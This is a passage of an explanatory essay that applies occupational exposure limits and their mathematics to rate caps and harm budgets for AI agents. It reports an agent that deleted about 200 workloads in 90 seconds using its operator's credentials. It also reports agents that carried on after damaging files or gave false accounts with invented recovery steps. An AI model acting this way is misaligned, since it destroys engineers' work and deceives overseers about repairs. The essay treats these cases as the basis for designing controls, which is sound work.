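For the roughly twenty gases and vapours they examined, $n$ ranged from about 0.8 to 3.5. When $n$ is 2, doubling the concentration cuts the safe time to a quarter. If 10 ppm is safe for an hour, the safe level for 10 minutes is 60 ppm with $n = 1$ but only 18 ppm with $n = 3$. The safe level for 8 hours is 1.25 ppm with $n = 1$ and 5 ppm with $n = 3$. The cautious choice is therefore a high $n$ for shorter times and a low $n$ for longer ones. The American committee that wrote emergency guidelines for airborne chemicals used 3 and 1 respectively when it had no data.

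Even with the exponent, the rule fails in some cases. Taken literally, the equation implies that any concentration eventually causes the harm, which is false for a substance that the body clears as fast as it arrives. For mild irritation of the eyes and nose, duration hardly matters, and the same committee usually set one concentration for all exposure times. When the concentration fluctuates, toxicologists commonly add up $C^n$ over time, which ignores the body's recovery between peaks.

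### One shift

Workplace limits mostly average exposure as if $n$ were 1. The eight-hour time-weighted average is

$$\text{TWA} = \frac{C_1 t_1 + C_2 t_2 + \dots}{8},$$

where $C_i$ is the concentration during a part of the shift that lasts $t_i$ hours. Suppose the welder spends 5 hours preparing parts in air with 0.2 milligrams of manganese per cubic metre, 2.5 hours welding in the open shop at 1.4, and half an hour welding inside a tank at 4. The average is

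$$\frac{0.2 \times 5 + 1.4 \times 2.5 + 4 \times 0.5}{8} = \frac{6.5}{8} \approx 0.81,$$

which is under the average of 1 that NIOSH recommends. In OSHA's version of the formula the divisor stays at 8 on longer shifts, so twelve hours at 0.7 count as 1.05.

An average alone permits extreme peaks. Fifteen minutes at 32 milligrams followed by clean air for the rest of the shift also averages exactly 1. A short-term limit prevents this by capping the average over any fifteen minutes. NIOSH's short-term limit for manganese is 3, so the half hour in the tank exceeds it even though the day's average is within the limit. OSHA's ceiling is 5, so that exposure is legal. A ceiling is supposed to apply at every instant, but instruments often can't measure an instant. OSHA then accepts a fifteen-minute average, so some ceilings work as short-term limits in practice.

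### Noise

Noise limits combine loudness and time in a single formula, and two American agencies disagree about how. OSHA allows 8 hours at 90 decibels and halves the time for every 5 decibels above that. NIOSH recommends at most 8 hours at 85 decibels and halves the time for every 3. This step is called the exchange rate. For a sound level $L$, the permitted hours are

$$T_{\text{OSHA}} = \frac{8}{2^{(L-90)/5}}, \qquad T_{\text{NIOSH}} = \frac{8}{2^{(L-85)/3}}.$$

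| Sound level (decibels) | OSHA | NIOSH |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 8 hours | 2 hours 31 minutes |
| 95 | 4 hours | 48 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours | 15 minutes |
| 105 | 1 hour | 5 minutes |
| 115 | 15 minutes | 28 seconds |

For a day with several noise levels, the time spent at each level is divided by the time permitted at that level, and the dose is the sum of these fractions. An hour at 100 decibels is half of OSHA's daily allowance and four times NIOSH's.

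NIOSH halves the allowed time for every 3-decibel increase, which doubles the sound energy, so it applies Haber's rule to energy. OSHA halves the time only for every 5-decibel increase, which more than triples the energy. In ten Berge's form, OSHA's exponent is about 0.6, which treats a short loud noise as less harmful than its energy suggests. The traditional defence of the 5-decibel rate is that factory noise is intermittent and ears recover a little in the quiet. That may be true of many factories, but the formula allows two hours at 100 decibels even if the noise is continuous. NIOSH also used the 5-decibel rate until 1998.

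### How much worse a peak can be

Averaging exposure, like adding up badge readings, loses no information about total harm if harm is proportional to exposure. If harm rises faster than exposure, the same average does more harm when the exposure is concentrated in peaks. If the harm per hour is proportional to the square of the concentration $C$, eight hours at 1 unit do 8 units of harm, while one hour at 8 units and seven hours in clean air do 64.

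More generally, squeezing an exposure into $1/m$ of the time makes the concentration $m$ times as high, so the harm becomes

$$(mC)^n \times \frac{t}{m} = m^{\,n-1} \times C^n t.$$

The factor $m^{n-1}$ is 1 when $n = 1$ and grows quickly when $n$ is larger. (When $n$ is below 1, as OSHA assumes for noise, peaks do less harm than steady exposure.)

The eight-hour limit caps total exposure, and a second limit over a shorter window restricts how much extra harm the timing can cause. The welder who breathes 32 milligrams for fifteen minutes stays within the eight-hour limit, but if $n$ is 2, the harm is 32 times that of a steady day at 1 milligram. Adding a short-term limit of three times the average limit would cap the harm at three times that of the steady day, provided the concentration is steady within each fifteen minutes.

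Radiation protection can use a period as long as a year for its dose limits because it assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose. The year's total would be a poor guide to skin burns, which occur only above a threshold, because a dose that burns the skin in one afternoon might do no visible damage if spread over twelve months.

### Two hundred deletions in ninety seconds

AI agents can concentrate a lot of harm into a very short peak. *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026) describes an incident at Anthropic, where Malhotra works on the systems that test and merge code. A cleanup agent had listed workloads (programs running on shared computers) that it classed as no longer useful. One step in its pipeline then returned nothing, which removed the filter meant to select those workloads, so the selection matched everything. The agent deleted about 200 workloads in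 90 seconds, affecting some 20 engineers. Some of the workloads were long training jobs that may not have saved their progress. The agent was using Malhotra's credentials, so it had permission for every deletion.

Afterwards, a neighbouring team capped the number of deletions per hour. Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the loop after a few tens of workloads.

Different caps would have stopped different versions of the accident. Suppose the options are a cap of 100 workloads per day, a cap of 20 per hour, and a ceiling of 5 per command. Suppose also that the agent stops at the first refusal. The table shows how many workloads the agent could delete under each limit. The last column covers a slower fault, in which an agent wrongly deletes 15 workloads an hour for a day.

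| Cap | 200 separate deletions in 90 seconds | One command that deletes all 200 | 15 an hour for 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per day | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 20 per hour | 20 | 0 | 360 |
| 5 per command | 200 | 0 | 360 |
| All three | 20 | 0 | 100 |

The hourly cap works best on the fast loop, which it stops after 9 seconds, but it misses the slow fault. The ceiling blocks the single sweeping command but does not stop a loop of small deletions. This assumes that the caps count workloads. If the hourly and daily caps counted commands instead, one command could delete all 200 workloads and use only one unit of the allowance.

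A cap's scope matters as much as its time window. The neighbouring team's cap applies separately to each type of resource and each namespace, a section of the system that often belongs to one person or team. If the 200 workloads had been spread evenly over 20 namespaces, each namespace would have lost ten, and a cap of 20 per namespace would not have triggered. An operator therefore also needs a cap on the total across namespaces.

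A short-term limit for manganese guards against peaks, which may do extra harm because the body cannot cope with so much at once. These caps serve a different purpose, since the two-hundredth deletion probably does about as much damage as the first. They slow the deletions so that people have time to notice. If one person's workload is deleted on Monday morning and the next is due to be deleted that afternoon, there is time to complain. A fast loop can use up each hour's allowance at once, so the worst loss is the hourly cap multiplied by the number of hours before anyone intervenes, rounded up. With a cap of 20, a delay of half an hour puts 20 workloads at risk. If the loop keeps retrying and nobody looks until the next day, it can delete all 200 in a little over nine hours under the same cap.

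That calculation fails for mistakes nobody notices, because without a time of discovery, no hourly cap is small enough. Malhotra's team lets an agent switch a disabled software test back on, because a mistake there causes a failure that shows up at once. Only people may switch a test off, because after a wrong choice every check still passes while a bug moves toward production.

### Fixed and rolling windows

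An hourly cap can reset on the hour or look back over the previous sixty minutes. With a fixed window, a loop that starts nine seconds before eleven o'clock can delete 20 workloads before the hour and 20 after it, or 40 in 18 seconds. With a rolling window, no sixty minutes can ever contain more than 20. The rolling version has to store the time of each deletion, which costs very little. (A third design refills the allowance gradually, and how fast it should refill depends on how long the harm lasts.)

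Radiation rules use fixed windows, so an American worker could legally receive 50 mSv in December and another 50 mSv in January. If cancer risk is proportional to total dose, this is no worse than the same 100 mSv spread over two years, and resetting the limit each year does little harm. An AI agent's errors come in bursts, so a rolling window seems clearly better for it.

### Budgets that hold only on average

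An operator can enforce these caps from outside, or a developer can try to train an agent to stay within a budget. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and receives numerical rewards for the results. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost $c_t$ for each step, such as the number of workloads deleted, and looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

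Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $d$ is the budget for one run, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the runs the policy might produce.

A common way to solve this is to turn the budget into a price. The model maximizes reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, as with an impact penalty, but the training program adjusts $\lambda$ after each batch of runs:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\bar{C} - d)\big),$$

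where $\bar{C}$ is the average cost per run in the batch and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. If the model overspends, the price rises, and if it underspends, the price falls. The developer therefore never has to guess what a deleted workload is worth in units of reward, which is a real advantage over a fixed penalty.

The weakness is in the word "average". Let the budget be 10 deletions per run. A policy that deletes nothing in 95% of runs and 200 workloads in the other 5% has an average of exactly 10, so it meets the budget, although one run in twenty exceeds it twentyfold. An average budget cannot promise more than this. For costs that are never negative, Markov's inequality gives

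$$P\Big(\sum_t c_t \ge kd\Big) \le \frac{1}{k},$$

so at most one run in twenty can cost 20 times the budget or more, and the example sits right at that bound.

Rarer disasters are a worse problem because training may not detect them. Suppose one run in 1,000 deletes 20,000 workloads. The true average is 20 per run, double the budget, but a batch of 500 runs has a 61% chance of containing no such run. The measured average is then zero, and the training program lowers the penalty for deletions when it should raise it. Many algorithms also discount later side effects. At a rate of 0.99 per step, a deletion at step 500 counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start, so a policy can keep its discounted total within the budget while doing most of its damage late.

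Exposure limits avoid this problem because they protect each worker separately. One radiotherapy worker at the Chongqing hospitals had a reading of 45.42 mSv, and the low average among staff did not make that acceptable.

One stricter version of the constraint caps the average side-effect total of the worst 5% of runs. In the first example that average is 200, which exceeds the cap. Another version shows the model its remaining budget and trains it to stop at zero. Both make large overruns less likely but still possible, because the model can meet a situation that training did not cover. Written instructions can also fail. Malhotra reports that a sentence of guidance in an agent's context files works about 80% of the time. A counter outside the agent that blocks the twenty-first deletion, whatever the agent's reasons, works in every run as long as the agent cannot bypass it or change the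 identity it is counted under. Training is still useful, because an agent that rarely reaches the cap gets more work done.

### Reminders after two or three hours

Several governments have applied time windows to conversations with chatbots. New York's law requires companion services to tell users that they are not talking to a human (AGORA, *New York Senate Bill S3008C*). The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though this is required no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The law applies to users of any age (Morrison Foerster, *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*). It is in force, and in October 2026 the state added a second law that restricts twelve categories of companion features for under-18s (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*).

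California's first law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that the chatbot is not human (LegiScan, *CA SB243*). In September, Governor Newsom signed a stricter law named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must by default limit minors to one hour per continuous session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change the settings. Operators that do not determine their users' ages must apply the limits to everyone.

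*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its new limits begin on July 1. Because the law sets no later date for deleting the three-hour reminder, California seems likely to have neither the reminder nor the new limits for minors in the first half of 2027.

China's rules for services that offer continuing emotional interaction have been in force since July 15, 2026. Article 18, as fully translated into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), requires a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. It separately requires that users who show signs of dependence be reminded that they are reading AI output. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) instead ties the time reminder to signs of dependence. The rules exempt work assistants, which looks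 doubtful because people in the trial by Zhao and colleagues who used ChatGPT mostly for productivity became less lonely when they stopped.

The rules vary elsewhere in the United States. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with companion bot laws, some of which require a notice only at the start.

Only California's new law sets an exposure limit. It has two nested windows, like a short-term limit and a daily average. But it doesn't define how long a break must last before a new session begins, so a child might be able to stop for a minute and start another hour. A reminder doesn't limit use, and one tied to continuous use resets whenever the user leaves. Under a three-hour rule, someone who talks to a chatbot in three sessions of 2 hours 50 minutes spends eight and a half hours with it without getting a reminder.

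The evidence does not support any of these numbers. No published trial seems to have compared one hour with two or three. The heaviest user in the experiment by Fang and colleagues averaged less than a quarter of California's daily allowance, and Zhao and colleagues found no link between how many minutes people usually spent using AI each day and how much they benefited from giving it up. The best argument for capping single sessions is that distorted beliefs tended to grow within the conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined, but they did not identify a safe length.

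Notices that a companion is not a real person may also change little. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 1119* (2026), cites research that users are often fully aware of this when they reflect, and respond to the companion emotionally all the same. A prompt to take a break is more promising, because people do lose track of time, and a useless prompt hardly inconveniences them.

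One or two hours may still be a sensible default for a fourteen-year-old, just as a household limit on television can be sensible without a dose-response curve to support it. The hours would be easy to test, though. New York requires a notice at least every three hours and China requires a reminder every two, but operators can send them more often. An operator could randomly assign adult users to different intervals and see whether those who received more frequent reminders stopped earlier, slept more or felt less lonely a month later.

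## Harm that persists, and budgets that refill

An hourly cap on deletions gives an agent a new allowance every hour, even if nobody has restored what it deleted the hour before. Annual dose limits also reset, so a radiation worker starts each January with a full allowance. Whether a reset is safe depends on how much of the earlier harm remains. Some harm clears by itself, some lasts until someone repairs it, and some is permanent.

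### Intake, clearance and half-life

The amount of a substance in the body at a given time is the body burden. The one-compartment model treats the body as a single tank. A person takes in $I$ units a day and clears a constant fraction $k$ of whatever is in the tank, so the burden $B$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = I - kB.$$

Clearance speeds up as the burden grows, until it equals intake. The burden then stays at its steady state,

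$$B_{ss} = \frac{I}{k} = \frac{I \times t_{1/2}}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44 \times I \times t_{1/2},$$

where $t_{1/2}$ is the half-life, the time the body needs to clear half of the burden once intake stops. It takes about 3.3 half-lives to get 90% of the way to the steady state.

The table shows the burden of someone who takes in one unit every day for 40 years and then stops.

| Half-life | After 1 year | After 40 years | Steady state | One year after stopping |
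|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 1 month | 43 | 43 | 43 | 0.01 |
| 10 years | 353 | 4,940 | 5,270 | 4,610 |

The same daily intake produces a final burden more than 3,000 times higher when the half-life is ten years than when it is one day. With a one-day half-life, a daily limit is enough, because last week's intake has almost gone. With a ten-year half-life, today's intake is a very poor guide to the burden. To keep the burden below $B_{max}$ indefinitely, a regulator has to hold intake to $k B_{max}$, where $k$ is the clearance rate constant, so slower clearance requires a lower limit.

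### A dry-cleaning solvent and lead

Perchloroethylene, a solvent used in dry cleaning, leaves body fat with a half-life of about 55 hours. On Monday morning, a dry cleaner's fat still holds about 45% of the solvent it held when work ended on Friday afternoon. If every shift is the same, the amount rises through the week and is about 43% higher on Friday evening than on Monday evening. It doesn't build up over years, though, and most of it is gone after a two-week holiday.

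Lead stays in the body much longer. Its half-life in blood is about a month, but the body stores most of its lead in bone, where the half-life is 10 to 30 years. Bone slowly releases lead back into the blood, so a model of lead in the body needs more than one tank.

Long shifts add to the burden because the worker takes in more and has less time to recover before the next shift. This hardly matters for a solvent with a half-life of one hour, because the burden after twelve hours is less than 1% higher than after eight. For lead, OSHA limits the average concentration over eight hours to 50 micrograms per cubic metre and lowers it on longer days to 400 divided by the hours worked, which is 33 for a twelve-hour shift. This keeps the permitted daily total constant, but lead in blood depends more on the total over weeks. The rule allows a weekly total of 1,200 microgram-hours per cubic metre for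 someone who works three twelve-hour shifts, and 2,000 for someone who works five eight-hour shifts.

Air limits control how fast lead enters the body, while a separate American rule, medical removal, limits how much builds up there. If two blood tests show at least 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre, the employer must move the worker to a job without significant lead exposure. An average of 50 or more over recent tests also triggers removal, unless the latest result is below 40. The worker can return after two consecutive results below 40. The employer must maintain the worker's pay for up to 18 months, which gives workers less reason to avoid the test.

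How long removal lasts depends on how much lead is in the worker's bones. Suppose a worker's blood lead level is 60 and the lead clears with a half-life of 30 days. With no lead in the bones, the level would fall below 40 in about 18 days. If the bones release enough lead to hold the blood at 25, it takes 37 days, and if they hold it at 38, it takes 104. A fixed two-month break would be longer than necessary in the first two cases and too short in the third. A blood test avoids this problem because it measures how much lead has cleared. The removal and return levels are a matter of policy, and Michigan lowered both in December 2018, according to Michigan State University's *2020 2021 Lead Report*.

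### Charging decades of dose at once

Excretion and radioactive decay both reduce the amount of radioactive material in the body. Their rates add, so the combined half-life is shorter than either one alone. Caesium-137 takes 30 years to lose half its radioactivity, but the body excretes half of it in about 110 days, so the combined half-life is about 109 days. Plutonium decays slowly and stays in the liver and bones for decades.

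A worker who inhales plutonium today will therefore receive a dose from it every year for the rest of their life. Radiation protection charges all of this to the year of the intake, as a committed dose. If $\dot{E}(t)$ is the dose rate $t$ years after the intake, the committed dose for an adult is

$$E(50) = \int_0^{50} \dot{E}(t)\, dt.$$

Suppose a substance has a combined half-life of 20 years and gives a worker 1 mSv in the first year. The committed dose is about 24 mSv, so this one intake exceeds an annual limit of 20 mSv even though the worker has received only a small part of the dose.

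Without this rule, the worker could inhale the same amount every January and stay under 20 mSv a year for 32 years. The dose would pass the limit in the thirty-third year, and stopping the intakes then would come too late to prevent a high dose, because the material already in the body would still deliver about 19 mSv the following year. The rule also stops an employer from leaving most of the dose for the worker's next employer to count.

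The NRC turns the committed dose into limits that a workplace can check. The annual limit on intake is the amount of a substance that would give a committed dose of 50 mSv, or 500 mSv to any one organ if that is stricter. A standard worker breathes 2,400 cubic metres of air a year (1.2 cubic metres an hour for 2,000 hours), so dividing the annual limit by 2,400 gives the limit on the substance's concentration in each cubic metre of air.

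The rule's drawback is that it sometimes counts doses that nobody receives. A 60-year-old who inhales the substance above and dies at 85 will have received only about 17 of the 24 mSv. This seems acceptable, because the rule catches the problem while someone can still act on it.

### Limits over five years or a working life

If cancer risk is proportional to total dose, the risk from one year's dose remains when the next year begins. An annual limit still caps the total because careers end. Someone who received 50 mSv every year from 18 to 65 would accumulate 2,350 mSv. At ICRP's estimate of 5% per sievert, the harm would be roughly 12%. At 20 mSv a year, the total would be 940 mSv and the harm about 5%.

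The United States once capped the total explicitly. Before NRC revised its rules in 1991, a worker of age $N$ could have a lifetime dose of up to

$$5 \times (N - 18) \text{ rem},$$

where one rem is 10 mSv. As long as the total stayed below this, the worker could receive 3 rem in any quarter, or 12 rem (120 mSv) in a year. Unused allowance accumulated, so someone who started radiation work at 40 had 110 rem available. Receiving 12 rem a year while earning 5 more, this person could continue at 120 mSv a year for over fifteen years.

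ICRP limits exposure to an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, which allows some variation between years but much less accumulation. NRC declined to adopt it in 1991, citing its regulatory experience, and kept a flat annual limit.

The NRC's July 2026 proposal would let workers use allowance left over from earlier years. Under a "planned occupational dose limit extension", a worker could receive up to 100 mSv in a year, as long as the total for that year and the previous four stayed within 250 mSv. The employer would have to authorize the extra dose in writing beforehand, inform the worker of the risks and check the worker's records for all five years. Minors and women who had declared a pregnancy could not take part.

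The planned special exposure procedure already permits doubled doses, but it has a lifetime cap of five times the annual limit and requires the worker's full dose history. Employers have not used it since it was added to the rules in 1991. The NRC blames the paperwork and notes that employers add shielding or spread the work over more people instead, which it considers sometimes more expensive than the risk justifies.

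The table compares the most that each rule permits, leaving out planned special exposures.

| Rule | In one year | In five years |
|---|---|---|
| United States before 1991, with enough unused allowance | 120 mSv | 600 mSv |
| ICRP | 50 mSv | 100 mSv in a set period |
| United States now | 50 mSv | 250 mSv |
| NRC proposal | 100 mSv | 350 mSv |

The 350 mSv in the last row exceeds the proposal's five-year limit of 250 because that limit applies only when an employer authorizes an extension. The proposed text also excludes extension doses from the ordinary annual limit in later years, so a worker with no earlier dose could apparently receive 100 mSv in each of two years and then 50 in each of the next three.

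NRC defends the extension by describing annual limits as "essentially fractionated lifetime totals". It argues that if 50 mSv every year is acceptable, then so is a smaller dose one year and a larger one later. The arithmetic is correct under the linear model, and the average over a career could not exceed 50 mSv a year. But American workers rarely receive even a small fraction of the limit, so the extension would permit doses that might not otherwise occur. The argument also depends on the kind of harm, and NRC excludes the lens of the eye from the extension because it is uncertain about the risk there.

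The proposal also changes which accidents employers must report. Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026), in *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*, explain that an employer would have to report an unplanned dose above the annual limit only if the worker's five-year total exceeded 250 mSv. A worker who had received 10 mSv a year for four years could then receive 180 mSv in the fifth without triggering this report, although separate rules on serious incidents might still apply. This seems a mistake even if a five-year total is the right measure of cancer risk, because an unexpected 180 mSv is also evidence that equipment or procedures have failed.

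The public comment period closed on August 31. The NRC expected to finish the rule within months, and the ordinary dose limits are not changing, according to McDermott (2026) in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*.

### How fast an AI budget can refill

Unlike a worker's career, an AI agent's deployment has no set end. If the agent causes permanent harm and its budget resets every year, the total harm grows for as long as the agent keeps running.

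Medical removal suggests a better rule: a budget may refill only as fast as the harm is repaired. Let $H$ be the harm that nobody has yet repaired, $x$ the rate of new harm and $r$ the rate of repair. If the operator will tolerate at most $H_{max}$, the remaining budget is $A = H_{max} - H$, and

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = r - x.$$

The budget grows with repairs and shrinks with new harm. Time alone adds nothing.

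Suppose an operator will tolerate 50 damaged files at once. If staff repair half of the outstanding damage every two days, the agent can damage about 17 files a day indefinitely ($50 \times \ln 2 / 2$). But repair teams often have a fixed capacity. If the team can restore 10 files a day and the budget lets the agent damage 12, the backlog grows by 2 a day instead of leveling off as lead in the body does under constant exposure, and it passes 50 after 25 days.

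A budget for side effects can refill on a schedule if repairs are reliably faster than the refill, for example if a program restores all unapproved changes every night. Otherwise an operator needs two separate limits. An hourly cap can refill on a schedule, since its purpose is to slow the agent down so that people notice mistakes. The cap on outstanding harm should refill only when someone confirms a repair.

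Malhotra proposes an "undo test" for deciding how much freedom an agent should have, based on whether the agent can restore the previous state by itself and how bad the damage would be if the action were wrong. If the agent can undo the action and the possible damage is acceptable, the system records the action and lets it proceed. Otherwise a second person has to approve it, and the system records why.

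Malhotra's example is a feature flag, a switch that turns a new feature on for some users. An agent may turn a feature on for all staff and test systems, look at the bugs people report, and turn it off again, but it needs a person's approval to release the feature to customers. By the same test, an agent that has reached its cap needs approval to delete a colleague's running job, because nobody can easily restore it.

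The test is a sensible way to separate harm that clears from harm that doesn't, but it covers only one action at a time. An agent might be able to undo any one of 10,000 changes and still leave a mess that takes weeks to sort out. Harm also persists if nobody undoes the change, as when an agent could restore a file but never notices that it deleted the wrong one.

### Files, emails, credentials and skills

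When an agent deletes a file that can be restored from backup, the operator deducts the deletion from the agent's budget and returns that amount once the file is back. But if the company keeps backups for 30 days, a deletion that nobody notices becomes permanent on day 31, and the deduction should then become permanent too.

Many files cannot be restored. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harmful cases were unrecoverable, with total data loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. People are probably more likely to report a permanent loss than one they fixed in a minute, so the unrecoverable share of all mistakes may be lower. Even a successful repair can take hours of someone's time, which a full refund to the budget would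 not account for.

The agent's own account is not good enough evidence of a repair. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account, sometimes inventing recovery steps. A program outside the agent should compare the restored file with the backup before returning any allowance.

Operators can also make more harm reversible. The same paper introduces YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them, and takes snapshots as the agent works. Agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the changes stayed in the staging area, where the user could still reject them. Staging cannot undo anything that has already left the computer.

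If an agent emails a client the wrong meeting time, a correction sent that afternoon repairs nearly all of the harm, so the operator can restore most of the allowance the mistake used. If the agent emails the client a confidential price list, the client still knows the prices after an apology, so the operator can restore little or none of the allowance. Holding outgoing messages for ten minutes would let a person stop some of these mistakes before they reach the client.

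Replacing a leaked password or access key ends future access immediately, but it doesn't undo the harm if an attacker has already used the key to copy a customer database. Committed dose is a good model for this. The operator would charge the whole expected loss on the day of the leak and return part of it if reliable logs later show that nobody used the key. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's budget for purchasing agents already charges expected losses in advance.

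Lost skills recover through practice, if they recover at all. A doctor who relies on AI for a month and then takes a month's holiday has no chance to rebuild the skill and may lose more of it. An allowance of AI-assisted colonoscopies that resets every week would therefore make little sense. Requiring a minimum number of colonoscopies without AI would better match how skills recover. Nobody knows how many would be enough, so a hospital would need to keep checking its doctors' detection rates without AI.

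### Privacy loss adds up and does not clear

Engineers have already built software budgets for a harm that never clears. Differential privacy is a method of adding random noise to data so that each report reveals only a limited amount about any person. In the version that runs on a user's own device, a system has privacy loss $\varepsilon$ if, for any two values $v$ and $v'$ that the user might have and any report $s$,

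$$P(s \mid v) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(s \mid v').$$

Seeing the report can therefore change the odds between the two values by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, which is about 2.7 when $\varepsilon$ is 1.

Now suppose the device sends two reports with independent noise. Their probabilities multiply, so

$$P(s_1, s_2 \mid v) \le e^{\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2} P(s_1, s_2 \mid v').$$

Under basic composition, the total loss is at most the sum of the individual losses. More refined calculations sometimes give a smaller total, but a later report never cancels what an earlier one revealed.

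Repeated reports weaken privacy. Suppose a phone reports a yes-or-no fact about its owner once a day and flips the answer with probability $1/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a single report is correct 73% of the time. Someone who collects 31 daily reports about the same fact and takes the majority answer is right 99.7% of the time.

In 2016 Apple began using differential privacy to collect data such as which emojis people typed. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked out its settings by examining the software and watching it run. Each item of data had a privacy loss of only 1 or 2, but the four features that Apple had first announced could together use up to 16 a day:

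| Feature | Loss per item | Items per day | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emojis | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A loss of 16 allows the odds to change by a factor of almost nine million. The budget renewed every day and had no lifetime cap, so the permitted total after a year was 5,840. Unused budget rolled over, so someone who typed no emojis for 20 days and then typed two in each of ten languages could have ten sent that day and ten the next.

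These are upper bounds on what the system permitted. The actual maximum was 14 a day on the iPhone and 6 on the Mac, where links into apps did not yet work. Apple also sent the reports without user or device identifiers and said that it periodically deleted them from its servers. An outsider would have to link a person's reports before averaging them. Tang and colleagues called for research on how much protection this gives. They also asked Apple to publish its settings, let users change them, and set sensible limits for each day and for the life of the device.

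In a test version of the next iPhone operating system, Tang and colleagues found that the permitted daily loss had risen by at least 29. Apple later published an overview of its settings, including a loss of 4 for each emoji report and a limit of one report a day. That addressed the complaint about secrecy, but the allowance still renewed each day, so the permitted loss for emojis alone is 1,460 a year.

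Daily resets are reasonable for facts that change from day to day. Knowing that someone used a birthday cake emoji on Tuesday reveals little about their emoji use on Wednesday. But a person's native language or chronic illness does not change overnight, so each new report about it adds to what earlier ones revealed. Similarly, an AI assistant that shares details about its user with shops or other agents could have a daily allowance for the user's current location, but for a medical diagnosis it would need a cap that never resets.

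## Adding up many sources and dividing a total among them

A welder may breathe manganese, ozone and solvent vapour during the same shift, and a company may run hundreds of AI agents at once. The total can do harm even if every source stays under its own limit. Someone has to decide how to add the sources and how much of the allowed total each one may use.

### Fractions of a limit

Regulators can't usefully add up milligrams of different substances, but they can add up fractions of the limits. The US Code of Federal Regulations requires employers to do this for mixtures in workplace air. If $C_i$ is the concentration of substance $i$ and $L_i$ is its limit, the sum

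$$E_m = \frac{C_1}{L_1} + \frac{C_2}{L_2} + \dots + \frac{C_n}{L_n}$$

must not exceed 1. In OSHA's example, a worker breathes three substances at 500, 45 and 40 parts per million, and their limits are 1,000, 200 and 200. The sum is $0.5 + 0.225 + 0.2 = 0.925$, so the exposure is legal. If the second concentration rose to 65, the sum would be 1.025 and the employer would be breaking the rule, although no substance would be above half of its own limit.

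The sum is only as reliable as the limits used to calculate it. EPA's safe level of manganese for the public is a sixth of the Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry's, so the same concentration of manganese in the air adds six times as much to a sum that uses EPA's level.

It also matters whether the substances harm the same part of the body. The federal text covers any mixture of air contaminants, while a rule published by the Washington State Legislature applies the formula only to substances "with additive health effects". The narrower rule seems better, because someone at 60% of the limit for a liver poison and 60% of the limit for an eye irritant is not 20% over a safe level for either organ.

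### Eight chemicals with no detectable effect

Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002), in *Something from "nothing"*, mixed eight chemicals that weakly imitate estrogen, including bisphenol A, and tested the mixture on yeast cells engineered to respond to the hormone. They set the proportions by potency so that no chemical would dominate, and kept each one well below the concentration at which it had a detectable effect by itself. Together, the eight had a substantial effect.

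The experiment also compared ways of predicting that effect. One is independent action, which assumes that each chemical works separately. If $E_i$ is the effect of chemical $i$ alone, the joint effect is

$$E = 1 - (1-E_1)(1-E_2)\cdots(1-E_n).$$

Another model, concentration addition, treats the chemicals as stronger or weaker dilutions of the same substance, so eight small doses of equal strength act like one dose eight times as large.

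The two predictions can differ widely. Suppose that each of the eight chemicals has a 1% effect alone, too small to detect. Independent action predicts a joint effect of $1 - 0.99^8$, or 7.7%. Under concentration addition, the joint effect depends on the dose-response curve. If a dose $d$ of any of the chemicals has an effect of $d^2/(1+d^2)$, the predicted joint effect is 39%, because the mixture acts like eight times the dose that has a 1% effect. In the yeast experiment, concentration addition predicted the results very well and independent action clearly underestimated them.

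Exposures are easiest to add up when the chemicals all imitate the same hormone. Backhaus, Scholze and colleagues (2025), in *Including a Mixture Allocation Factor in the REACH Revision is Crucial*, cite a harder case in which rats received 15 phthalates and pesticides that work by different mechanisms, each at a dose below its no-observed-adverse-effect level. The mixture still caused malformed reproductive organs.

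### When addition fails

Some substances make each other more toxic, and others partly cancel out. According to Backhaus and colleagues, clear effects of either kind appeared in only about 5% of mixture experiments, mostly those with a few substances at high concentrations. The World Health Organization and the European Food Safety Authority therefore assume addition unless there is evidence against it. The 5% figure is a reasonable basis for a default, although it comes from a review by some of the same researchers, and laboratory mixtures are not a random sample of real ones.

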